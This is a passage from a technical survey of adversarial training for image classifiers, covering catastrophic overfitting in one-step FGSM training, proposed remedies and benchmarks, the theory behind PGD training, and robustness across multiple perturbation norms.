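Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of FGSM images and 0.0% of PGD images. They attributed this to label leaking, and noted that FGSM is a reasonable training attack at small ε, where the loss is often close to linear.

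Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, found that the failure happens suddenly. The network becomes robust to both FGSM and PGD, then loses its robustness to PGD within about an epoch. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

A small example shows how the network can resist the full step and still be vulnerable. Suppose that at a fraction t of the full FGSM step, the correct class leads by a margin of

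1 − 6t + 6t².

The margin is 1 at the clean image, −0.5 halfway through the step, and 1 at the end. FGSM follows the initial slope past the dip and produces a correctly classified image. Training on that image does not penalize the dip, which an attack with smaller steps can easily find.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the event in unusual detail, using a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM at 8/255. From one epoch to the next, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall took only about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. These measurements are from two checkpoints 100 batches apart:

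| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The collapse would look like progress in a training log that recorded only clean and FGSM accuracy. Accuracy under a weak iterative attack can also be misleading. It rose to 86% under an attack with three steps of 2/255 while the network was failing against ten-step PGD.

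The pattern is similar at a larger radius. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained at 16/255 with a random start. The best checkpoint had an accuracy of 54.7% on clean inputs, 34.3% under FGSM and 26.0% under ten-step PGD. By the end of training, these figures were 80.8%, 76.6% and 0.0%.

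### Random starts and aligned gradients

Wong, Rice and Kolter repaired FGSM training by drawing η uniformly from the l∞ ball and taking the gradient there:

δ = clip(η + α sign(g(x + η))), with α = 1.25ε.

Here g(x + η) is the input gradient at x + η, and clip limits each entry to [−ε, ε]. The repair needs no extra pass. Training reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in six minutes, and 43% on ImageNet at 2/255 in 12 hours.

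The repair fails at larger radii. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 this way and tested them with AutoAttack. Accuracy was 54.9% at a radius of 4/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, but 0.0% at 12/255 and 16/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that the random start helps mainly because it makes the perturbation shorter, not because it adds randomness. With α = ε, about half of the coordinates end at their limit and the rest spread evenly between zero and the limit, so the perturbation has 82% of the l2 length of a sign step. With α = 1.25ε, the figure is 89%.

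Perturbation length alone can't explain the collapse. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposed N-FGSM, which draws stronger noise and doesn't clip the result to the ball. With noise up to 2ε and a gradient step of size ε, the perturbation is about 53% longer than a sign step. Yet in Mehouachi and Jabari's tests, N-FGSM kept 30.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 12/255 and 22.5% at 16/255. The extra noise also makes the training perturbation harder to predict, which may matter more than its length.

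Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, acts on the curvature of the loss. It adds the penalty

λ[1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))]

to the training loss, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, η is uniform noise in the ball and λ is a weight. The penalty is zero when the gradients point the same way, as they do for a linear loss. GradAlign prevents collapse at radii where the random start fails, but like the gradient penalty it needs second derivatives, which take much more computation.

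### l_p-FGSM and the participation ratio

Mehouachi and Jabari changed the norm instead. In their CIFAR-10 tests, training with sign steps at an l∞ radius of 8/255 collapsed, while training with l2 steps at a radius of 32/255 did not. They therefore developed l_p-FGSM, which uses norms between l2 and l∞.

They start from an equation for the worst perturbation itself. If the loss is convex inside the ball, its maximum lies on the boundary and satisfies

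δ = ε sign(g(x + δ)) (|g(x + δ)| / ‖g(x + δ)‖_q)^(q−1),

coordinate by coordinate. This is the formula for the best linear step, except that the gradient is the one at the attacked input. A solution has a Frank–Wolfe gap of zero, so it may be a poor stopping point rather than the true maximum.

An attacker can look for a solution by inserting δ = 0 on the right-hand side, then inserting the result, and so on. For p = 2, Mehouachi and Jabari prove that this converges if

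2ε‖H‖ / ‖g(x)‖₂ < 1,

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in the ball. In the two-variable example of the PGD section, this covers radii below 0.51. With p = ∞ and a radius of 1, the iteration goes from the origin to (1, 1), then to (0, −1), then back to (1, 1), and never settles.

Training uses only the first iteration, which is the ordinary one-step attack for the chosen norm. The equation motivates the method, but training differs from FGSM training only in the value of p.

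No single value of p worked well everywhere. On CIFAR-10, values of 32 and above gave better robustness at first but then led to collapse. On CIFAR-100, training already failed at p = 16. Training at p = 2 or 4 was stable, but the networks kept only 20% to 40% accuracy under 50-step PGD.

Mehouachi and Jabari suspected that collapse occurs when a few pixels dominate the gradient. They measure this with a participation ratio, adapted from quantum mechanics:

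PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)².

The ratio PR₁ is n when all slopes have the same size and 1 when only one slope is nonzero. For the gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), it is 1/0.46 = 2.17 out of a possible 3. If no slope is zero, the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g) is √(PR₁/n), so the sign step points well away from the gradient when PR₁ is small compared with n. Lowering p towards 2 turns the step back towards the gradient.

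The adaptive version chooses p for each image so as to reduce this angle θ by a small fraction β, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. An approximation gives

q = 1 + [cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1] / ΔH, and p = q/(q − 1).

The entropy gap ΔH also measures how uneven the slopes g_i are. It is the sum of ρ_i log ρ_i minus the average of log ρ_i, where ρ_i = |g_i|/‖g‖₁. If the slopes are normally distributed with mean zero, β = 0.01 gives p ≈ 143 and β = 0.1 gives p ≈ 16.

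This rule doesn't lower p for every concentrated gradient. If the sizes of the 3,072 slopes in a CIFAR-10 image follow an exponential distribution, PR₁ is about n/2, and β = 0.01 gives p ≈ 128. Under a more concentrated gamma distribution, with PR₁ = n/5, p rises to about 182. If instead one slope is 55 times as large as all the others, which are equal, PR₁ is about n/2, as in the exponential case, but p is only about 10. Mehouachi and Jabari report that PR₁ and the entropy gap both fall sharply at the collapse. This is closer to the case of one large slope, where the rule does lower p.

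### Results of l_p-FGSM

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Each network was tested at the same radius used in its training. ZeroGrad is FGSM training that sets the smallest gradient entries to zero.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive l_p-FGSM | 69.6% | 51.3% | 41.1% | 37.2% |
| FGSM with random start | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
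| N-FGSM | 69.1% | 49.5% | 36.8% | 25.1% |
| GradAlign | 69.8% | 50.1% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| ZeroGrad | 69.2% | 48.3% | 28.3% | 14.7% |

At 16/255, l_p-FGSM leads N-FGSM by 12 percentage points under PGD. The lead shrinks to 3.4 points under AutoAttack, 25.9% against 22.5%. But the two sets of results must come from different networks, because FGSM with a random start scored 0.0% at 8/255 under PGD and 35.8% under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. The random start evidently failed in one set of training runs and worked in the other.

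Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At a perturbation size of 6/255, accuracy under PGD was 0.08% after training with FGSM, 17.1% with N-FGSM and 19.8% with l_p-FGSM. At 2/255, the three methods were within 0.3 percentage points of one another. The FGSM and N-FGSM figures come from an earlier paper.

Mehouachi and Jabari claim in the main text that the adaptive method prevented collapse in every configuration. But in a later test on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04, reported in the supplement, plain l_p-FGSM collapsed late in training. They recommend a larger β in that case, so the method still needs tuning for each dataset.

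### Shape or size

The comparison that motivated l_p-FGSM changes both the norm and the length of the perturbation. A sign step at 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74, which is 14 times the length of the l2 step (32/255, or 0.125). We therefore can't tell whether training collapsed because of the shape of the l∞ ball or because of the length of the perturbation.

Mehouachi and Jabari's own results show that short sign steps are stable too. FGSM training at 2/255 gave 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and training at 4/255 gave 61.6%. Those steps are 3.5 and 7 times as long as the l2 steps in the original comparison. The contrast between the two norms is therefore not evidence that shape matters.

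The experiments with fixed p have the same problem. At a given ε, an l_p step has l2 length at most εn^(1/2 − 1/p), which is n^(−1/p) times the length of a sign step. For CIFAR-10 this gives:

| p | Greatest l2 length, relative to a sign step |
|---|---|
| 143 | 95% |
| 32 | 78% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 2 | 2% |

A network trained at p = 4 and ε = 8/255 therefore sees perturbations no longer than sign steps at about 1.1/255. Unsurprisingly, such training is stable and gives little protection at 8/255. Mehouachi and Jabari derive the formula for the length but never match the length across values of p.

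Two parts of their argument concern shape alone. The angle between the l_p step and the gradient doesn't depend on ε, and they prove that it grows with p. They also observe that when training with a fixed ε collapses, the participation ratio drops, meaning the gradient becomes more concentrated. But the proof doesn't connect the angle to collapse, and the drop could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

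The adaptive runs at large radii come closest to separating the effect of a perturbation's shape from that of its size. FGSM training collapsed at 8/255, while l_p-FGSM with β = 0.01 did not collapse at 16/255. If shorter perturbations were the only reason, they would have to be less than half as long as sign steps at 16/255. Unless the slopes are very uneven, this requires p below about 12. If the slopes were normally distributed, p would be about 143 and the perturbation only 5% shorter, so shape would have to explain most of the improvement. If one pixel dominated the gradient, p would be about 10 and size could be enough to explain the improvement.

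A control experiment could settle whether the choice of norm prevents collapse. It would train on sign steps, with each image's step shrunk to the l2 length of its l_p step. If this also prevented collapse, the norm would not be the cause.

Mehouachi and Jabari also use the participation ratio to explain why noise helps. They prove that adding enough noise to a concentrated gradient usually raises PR₁. Noise weaker than every slope lowers the expected ratio instead. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover random starts, which add noise to the image, not to the gradient.

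### Adaptive step sizes in SORA

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed step size. They took a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, much as the margin dips and recovers in the earlier example. They call this epsilon overfitting.

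Their method, SORA, adjusts the step to the curvature. Let s = sign(g) and let g′ be the gradient after a step αs. If the loss is quadratic, its slope along s changes steadily from ‖g‖₁ to s·g′ over the step. When the slope is falling, it reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − s·g′/‖g‖₁).

In the earlier example, the loss (defined here as the negative of the margin) has slope 6 at the start of the step and −6 at the end, so the formula gives half the original step, which is exactly where the margin is lowest.

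The calculation adds almost no work, because training already runs backpropagation on the attacked image and only has to continue it to the pixels. SORA uses a moving average over earlier batches, so each batch's step size depends on other images and slightly older weights. It also replaces the α in the numerator with 0.02, so the rule is exact only for steps of that size. The step size is at most 2ε, and each coordinate moves by a random amount between zero and the chosen step. The attacked image stays within the valid pixel range but may fall outside the ε-ball.

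At 8/255, the rule chooses the maximum whenever the average of s·g′/‖g‖₁ is above about 0.68. This happened almost throughout training on CIFAR-10, so the adaptation did little there. It mattered on PathMNIST, a set of small pathology images, where SORA kept adjusting the step:

| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
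| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER, a penalty on abnormal attacked images | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

The other methods used settings published for different datasets. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings, but reported that none worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere.

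Removing the adaptive step size from SORA lowered its accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step for each coordinate lowered it only to 45.4%. This supports choosing the step by curvature. It only weakly supports the paper's claim that varied step sizes matter in themselves, though the random start still supplied some variety.

Their account is hard to reconcile with the convexity that Mehouachi and Jabari assume. If a loss is convex along the attack direction and rises at first, it keeps rising, so a full step always raises it more than half a step does. Mehouachi and Jabari plot losses that look convex after ten epochs of l_p training, and the assumption may hold for a healthy network, but it can't hold along the dip that FGSM misses.

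### Drifting weights

Pan looked at the weights rather than the input, saving both the current weights and a running average of them during training. While the current network lost its robustness, the averaged one kept 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones changed the FGSM training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing that loss therefore does almost nothing to push the network back toward the robust weights.

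This fits well with epsilon overfitting. The training loss depends only on images at the end of the FGSM step, so it can stay almost the same while a dip forms before that point. Both groups also saw similar warning signs. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. In Teymourian and colleagues' runs, the cosine between the gradients before and after the attack step began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separated.

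Accounts differ on how uniform the collapse is across images. SORA uses one step size for all images, on the assumption that the collapse is universal. Pan found that 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with small margins tended to fail first, and the order was similar in a second training run.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. With this reset and two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked scores, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, whereas two of four runs without the reset did. But only one of the four protected runs triggered the reset, and, as Pan notes, four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

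Pan's evidence for the explanation also comes from a different setting than the one where the remedy works. He measured the drift in plain FGSM training, where resetting fails because the average eventually drifts as well. Resetting works only with the added penalties, and in that setting he assumes that the drift has no persistent direction.

### A comparison with backdoors

Zhao and colleagues return to the idea that the perturbation contains information about the label. They compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to respond to a hidden pattern called a trigger. In their account, the network develops one pathway for the image and another for the FGSM perturbation, which acts as a weak trigger for the correct class.

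Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they added a term to the training loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. With this term, FGSM training with a random start didn't collapse, and the final network had 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD instead of 0.0%. This suggests that patterns shared within a class contribute to the collapse, though the extra term may also help by making perturbations more varied.

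Another of their measurements is harder to reconcile with class-specific triggers. In the healthy network, the distributions of perturbations for different classes were distinct, but after the collapse they overlapped completely by their measure. Any trigger that identifies the class must therefore lie in a component of the perturbation too small for that measure to detect.

Pan's account also differs from Zhao and colleagues' on what drives the change. If the network learned a useful trigger, the training loss should fall, but Pan found that the FGSM loss was no lower with the collapsed weights than with the averaged ones. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, however, accuracy under FGSM rose from 34.3% at the best checkpoint to 76.6% at the end. Pan looked at a few epochs around the collapse, while Zhao and colleagues used a larger radius and compared the best checkpoint with the end of training.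 Both could be right if the weights drift first and the network learns to use the FGSM pattern afterwards, but neither paper tests this sequence.

### The remaining gap to PGD training

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared 21 training methods on equal terms. On CIFAR they used one architecture (ResNet-18), 100 epochs, no extra data and three runs per method. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a selection, with CIFAR-10 training time relative to plain FGSM:

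| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 3.5 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 3.5 |
| NuAT (nuclear-norm penalty) | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 1.5 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 1.3 |
| FGSM-PGI (starts from earlier perturbations) | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 1.3 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 2.8 |
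| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1.0 |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1.0 |

Pan and Yao say that fast methods can match or surpass PGD training. The fair comparison is with the first row. They state that they average the weights for every method, but the large difference between the first two rows suggests that plain PGD didn't benefit from this. Against the first row, the best one-step method in the benchmark trails PGD by 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, and matches it on Tiny-ImageNet. LIET needs about 40% of PGD's training time. GradAlign took longer to train than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and was less robust.

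These figures don't show that the methods are equally safe to train. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so a later collapse doesn't lower a method's score. This is why plain FGSM scores 37.3% rather than zero. Some methods also give inconsistent results between runs. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 points.

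Mehouachi and Jabari tested their method, l_p-FGSM, in the same benchmark. On CIFAR-10, l_p-FGSM alone reached 46.8%, far above FGSM with almost the same compute but slightly below N-FGSM. Adding a noisy start and a penalty on changes in the scores raised this to 49.6%, with 1.4 times the compute of FGSM. With sign steps in the same recipe, one of three runs collapsed and the other two averaged 49.3%. The change of norm (or the shorter step that results from it) therefore seems to help mainly by making training more reliable.

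Pan's guarded method matched PGD on CIFAR-10, at 50.45%, and slightly exceeded it on CIFAR-100, at 27.15%, and Tiny-ImageNet, at 20.5%. One run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD. The reset never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the improvement there came from the penalties. Pan tuned the strength of the penalties for each dataset, which could account for part of the 0.25-point lead on CIFAR-100.

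At 8/255 on small images, the measured gap is therefore at most a few tenths of a point, within the uncertainty of a test on 10,000 images. But the leading one-step methods use penalties that the PGD baseline lacks, and PGD training with comparable penalties might be more robust. The benchmark also doesn't include larger radii, where one-step training is most likely to collapse.

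## Training on many-step attacks in one norm or several

In PGD training, the usual benchmark for one-step methods, Mądry and colleagues run PGD against the current weights for every batch of images, replace the images with the attacked ones, and take an ordinary training step. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes seven sign steps of size 2 from a random start, with ε = 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. Seven steps can move a pixel by 14, nearly the full width of the ball. They run the attack once per batch, without restarts, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

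### The size of the network

A robust network has to classify the whole ball around each point correctly, which requires a more complicated decision boundary. A straight line may separate two sets of points and still cut through the squares around them. To test the effect of size, Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks could learn the digits from clean images, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every input. Larger networks did learn under PGD training, and their loss on attacked images fell as their size increased.

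On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Under PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1 points. At this scale, a larger network mainly reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images that came with training for robustness.

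### Danskin's theorem

PGD training holds δ fixed during the training step, as Huang and colleagues did with their one-step attacks. The general result that justifies this is Danskin's theorem, which dates from the 1960s and gives the slope of a maximum. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image, and let G(δ) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbation δ. The slope of φ in a direction h is

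φ′(θ; h) = the maximum of h·G(δ) over all worst-case perturbations δ.

If there is only one worst-case perturbation, the gradient of φ is G(δ), and training on the attacked image is gradient descent on the worst-case loss.

The theorem requires G to vary continuously with the weights and with δ, a condition that fails in networks with ReLU units or max-pooling. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land on a point where the slope jumps. The theorem also requires a global maximum, whereas PGD finds a local one. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which that local maximum is the highest point. Training then makes progress against the perturbations in that set, but possibly not against the others.

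*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for losses with kinks. This version still needs an exact maximum, and an inexact one can produce a useless training step. Suppose the loss is vδ, where v = 0.5 is the only weight and the perturbation δ is between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to v is 1, so training lowers v. If the attack stops at δ = 0, the gradient is zero and the training step leaves v unchanged.

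### When the training step raises the worst-case loss

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that if several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false.

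*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of slides by Cevher, gives a very small counterexample in which a training step raises the worst-case loss. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the training step makes θ negative and |θ| rises. However, θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have helped.

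A second weight makes the example more worrying. Let the loss be u + 2vδ, so that the worst-case loss is u + 2|v|, and start from u = v = 0. The gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 2), so a descent step of size η leads to (−η, −2η), where the worst-case loss is −η + 4η = 3η. The step raises the worst-case loss for every η > 0, although lowering u alone would have reduced it.

The original proof's mistake is to conclude that, because a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, a step in the opposite direction lowers it. This inference holds where φ has a gradient, but at a kink the loss can rise in both directions. In the example, G(δ) = (1, 2δ), so the slope along −(1, 2) is the maximum over δ of −1 − 4δ, which is 3 at δ = −1.

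Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several worst-case perturbations at once. The steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 average to (1, 0), and a step against that vector lowers the loss by η. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi approximates the steepest direction from a finite sample of worst-case perturbations, since there may be infinitely many.

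Near ties cause the same problem as exact ties, which may be rare in a real network. At v = 0.03, the perturbation δ = 1 is the only worst case, yet any step with η above 0.04 raises the worst-case loss. Near ties also seem to be common. Cevher's slides show that PGD runs from different starts end at perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses, which agrees with Mądry and colleagues' search from 100,000 starting points.

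Even so, training can still make progress after a step that raises the loss. In the two-weight example, the worst perturbation after the first step is δ = −1, with gradient (1, −2). The second step therefore leads to (−2η, 0), where the loss is −2η. Two ideal steps would have led to the same point. The errors cancel because this loss is convex in the weights. In that case, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient. Subgradient methods make progress over many steps, though single steps may raise the loss. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights, so this result is encouraging but doesn't prove that training one will work.

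The experiments give practitioners little reason to abandon PGD. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily throughout training. On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD and made networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation robust more quickly early in training. But Latorre and colleagues report that PGD still works better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why. DDi also needs several attacked versions of each image, so it takes more computation.

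### Which loss the attacker should raise

Cevher raises a separate objection in slides that draw on work with Robey and others. The trainer minimises the cross-entropy because it is an upper bound on the error rate, so pushing it down pushes down the error. The same argument doesn't justify an attacker maximising it, because raising an upper bound on the error rate needn't cause an error. The margin loss avoids this problem because it is positive only when the model makes an error.

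In their method, BETA, the attacker therefore maximises the margin for each wrong class and keeps the image with the largest margin, while the trainer still minimises the cross-entropy on that image. In their runs with ten-step attacks, BETA avoided the robust overfitting seen in PGD training, a decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training. However, BETA needs more computation because it runs one attack per wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10.

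### PGD training as a penalty on slopes

Training on a one-step attack is, to first order, the same as penalising the dual norm of the input gradient. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves a corresponding result for PGD, using all the network's scores together instead of a single loss.

Let f(x) be the list of scores, and let J be the matrix of their slopes at x, with one row per class and one column per pixel. In a ReLU network the scores change by exactly Jδ until some unit switches on or off. The operator norm of J measures how much it can stretch a perturbation:

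‖J‖_{p,q} = the maximum of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1.

Suppose the attacker maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q, the distance between the clean and attacked scores, where q is chosen freely and does not denote the dual exponent of p. As long as no unit switches, this distance equals ‖Jδ‖_q, and its maximum over the l_p ball is ε‖J‖_{p,q}. Adding λ times this attack loss to the ordinary loss therefore adds a penalty of λε‖J‖_{p,q}. If the network has only one score, J is a single row of slopes, and the penalty is λε times the dual norm of that row.

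The theorem goes further and matches the algorithms. Under its conditions, PGD is the power method, which finds the direction that a matrix stretches most. Each round has a forward pass, u = Jv, and a backward pass, Jᵀu, followed by rescaling to length 1. Take p = q = 2, let J have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and start from v = (0.6, 0.8):

| Round | Direction v | Stretch ‖Jv‖₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.800) | 1.44 |
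| 1 | (0.949, 0.316) | 1.92 |
| 2 | (0.997, 0.083) | 1.99 |

The maximum stretch is 2. For other values of p, the attacker replaces the rescaling with the best-step formula for that norm, which for p = ∞ means taking the sign of each gradient component.

The equivalence holds under these conditions:

- The whole ball lies in a region where no ReLU unit switches.
- The step size grows without limit, so that each projection forgets the previous point.
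- The attack loss is the l_q distance between clean and attacked scores, and p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.

Ordinary PGD training uses cross-entropy and small steps, and its balls usually cross many regions, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy. The experiments support the analogy. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear up to about the training radius. Roth and colleagues also trained networks directly with the penalty for p = q = 2, the largest singular value of J, and tuned them to the same clean accuracy. These networks were as robust as the adversarially trained ones. A penalty on each layer's weight matrix, which ignores the data, hardly improved robustness. The default test was a ten-step attack, so the absolute accuracies may be too high, but Roth and colleagues found the same pattern with more steps.

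PGD can miss the largest stretch even when it matches the power method. For l∞ perturbations with l1 or l2 distances between scores, computing the operator norm is NP-hard. Suppose J has rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with p = ∞ and q = 2. From v = (1, −1), the backward pass returns (1, −1), so the attack stays there with a stretch of 1.41, although the corner (1, 1) has a stretch of 2.45.

Roth and colleagues use their result to argue that training on one-step attacks protects poorly because one round of the power method may give a direction far from the best one. This is plausible for a network without catastrophic overfitting, but it can't explain catastrophic overfitting itself. The theorem assumes that the scores are linear in the ball, but in catastrophic overfitting the loss rises and then falls along the FGSM step.

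### Why two norms can require opposite features

A penalty on ‖J‖ for one norm can leave the network's slopes large in another. Tramèr and Boneh use an artificial task to show how severe this conflict can be. The label y is +1 or −1. The first feature equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is ηy plus normal noise of variance 1, where η is small and shrinks like 1/√d.

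With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of the weak features is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 99.87% of the time. The typical distances to the decision boundary are very different for the two obvious classifiers:

| Classifier uses | l∞ distance | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| The first feature | 1 | 1 |
| The sum of the others | 0.03 | 300 |

An l∞ attacker with radius 2η = 0.06 can't flip the first feature but can reverse the sum. An l1 attacker with radius 2 can flip the first feature but can hardly affect the sum.

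Any classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. Suppose the l1 attacker flips the first feature of every input labelled +1, and the l∞ attacker raises all the weak features by 2η on every input labelled −1. The two sets of attacked inputs then have the same distribution but opposite labels. The same is true with the labels exchanged, so no classifier can beat 50%. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations, and prove that l∞ noise and small rotations and shifts are nearly exclusive in a similar task.

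The theorem shows that robustness in one norm doesn't always carry over to another. It doesn't prove that real tasks have the same conflict, because the distribution it uses is far simpler than any set of photographs.

Real networks show smaller conflicts, and the weakest norm depends on the radii. On CIFAR-10, l∞-trained networks can be very weak in l1, as Croce and Hein's tests showed. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, ran AutoAttack on three l∞-trained ImageNet networks, at radii of 0.015 in l∞, 0.25 in l2 and 6 in l1:

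| Network's designers | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and others, 2022 | 80.0% | 55.4% | 77.4% | 71.3% |
| Salman and others, 2020 | 74.8% | 47.0% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Engstrom and others, 2019 | 70.0% | 37.9% | 65.0% | 44.4% |

All three did worst in the norm they had trained for. This doesn't show that l∞ training protects better in l2, because the l2 attacker was allowed much smaller changes. In an image with about 150,000 coordinates, a corner of the l∞ ball has l2 length 5.8, while the l2 attacker was limited to 0.25.

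### The worst attack or the average

A defender who wants a network to be robust in several norms has to train it on the union of the norms' balls. Combining two networks, each robust to one type of perturbation, may give a system that resists neither. Tramèr and Boneh instead train one network on several attacks. Their "max" strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the most harmful result, which matches an attacker who picks the most harmful norm for each image. Their "avg" strategy trains on all the results. Both strategies need a separate attack for each norm, so three norms take about three times as much computation as one.

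On CIFAR-10, with l1 and l∞ attacks, the "max" network's error rate on each attack was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on that attack alone. The l1 attack was SLIDE, which turned out to be fairly weak in later tests. Training on l∞ noise together with rotations and shifts raised error rates by a similar amount.

Results on MNIST were much worse. A network trained on l1, l2 and l∞ attacks had about 50% robust accuracy, although other networks resist each of these attacks individually. This was partly due to gradient masking. The network learned the same kind of brightness thresholds as Mądry's network, and training on gradient attacks couldn't correct the weakness because those attacks didn't find it. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that don't use gradients, which takes much more computation, or extending certified defences to several norms.

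Nobody designed the thresholds, which emerged during adversarial training. In Mądry's network, only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and all 3 acted as thresholds. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

### Choosing the norm at every step

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter merge the separate attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step works as follows:

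1. Compute the input gradient at x + δ.
2. For each norm, take its steepest ascent step from δ and project the result onto that norm's ball.
3. Compute the loss at each of the three candidates, and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.

The perturbation always stays in the union but can move from one ball to another. MSD computes one gradient per step and a loss for each candidate, whereas three separate attacks need three gradients.

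The next table compares the accuracy of MSD networks under the worst of all three norms with the best earlier approach:

| Data | Radii in l∞, l2 and l1 | Best earlier approach | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 2.0, 10 | 42.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03, 0.5, 12 | 40.6% | 47.0% |

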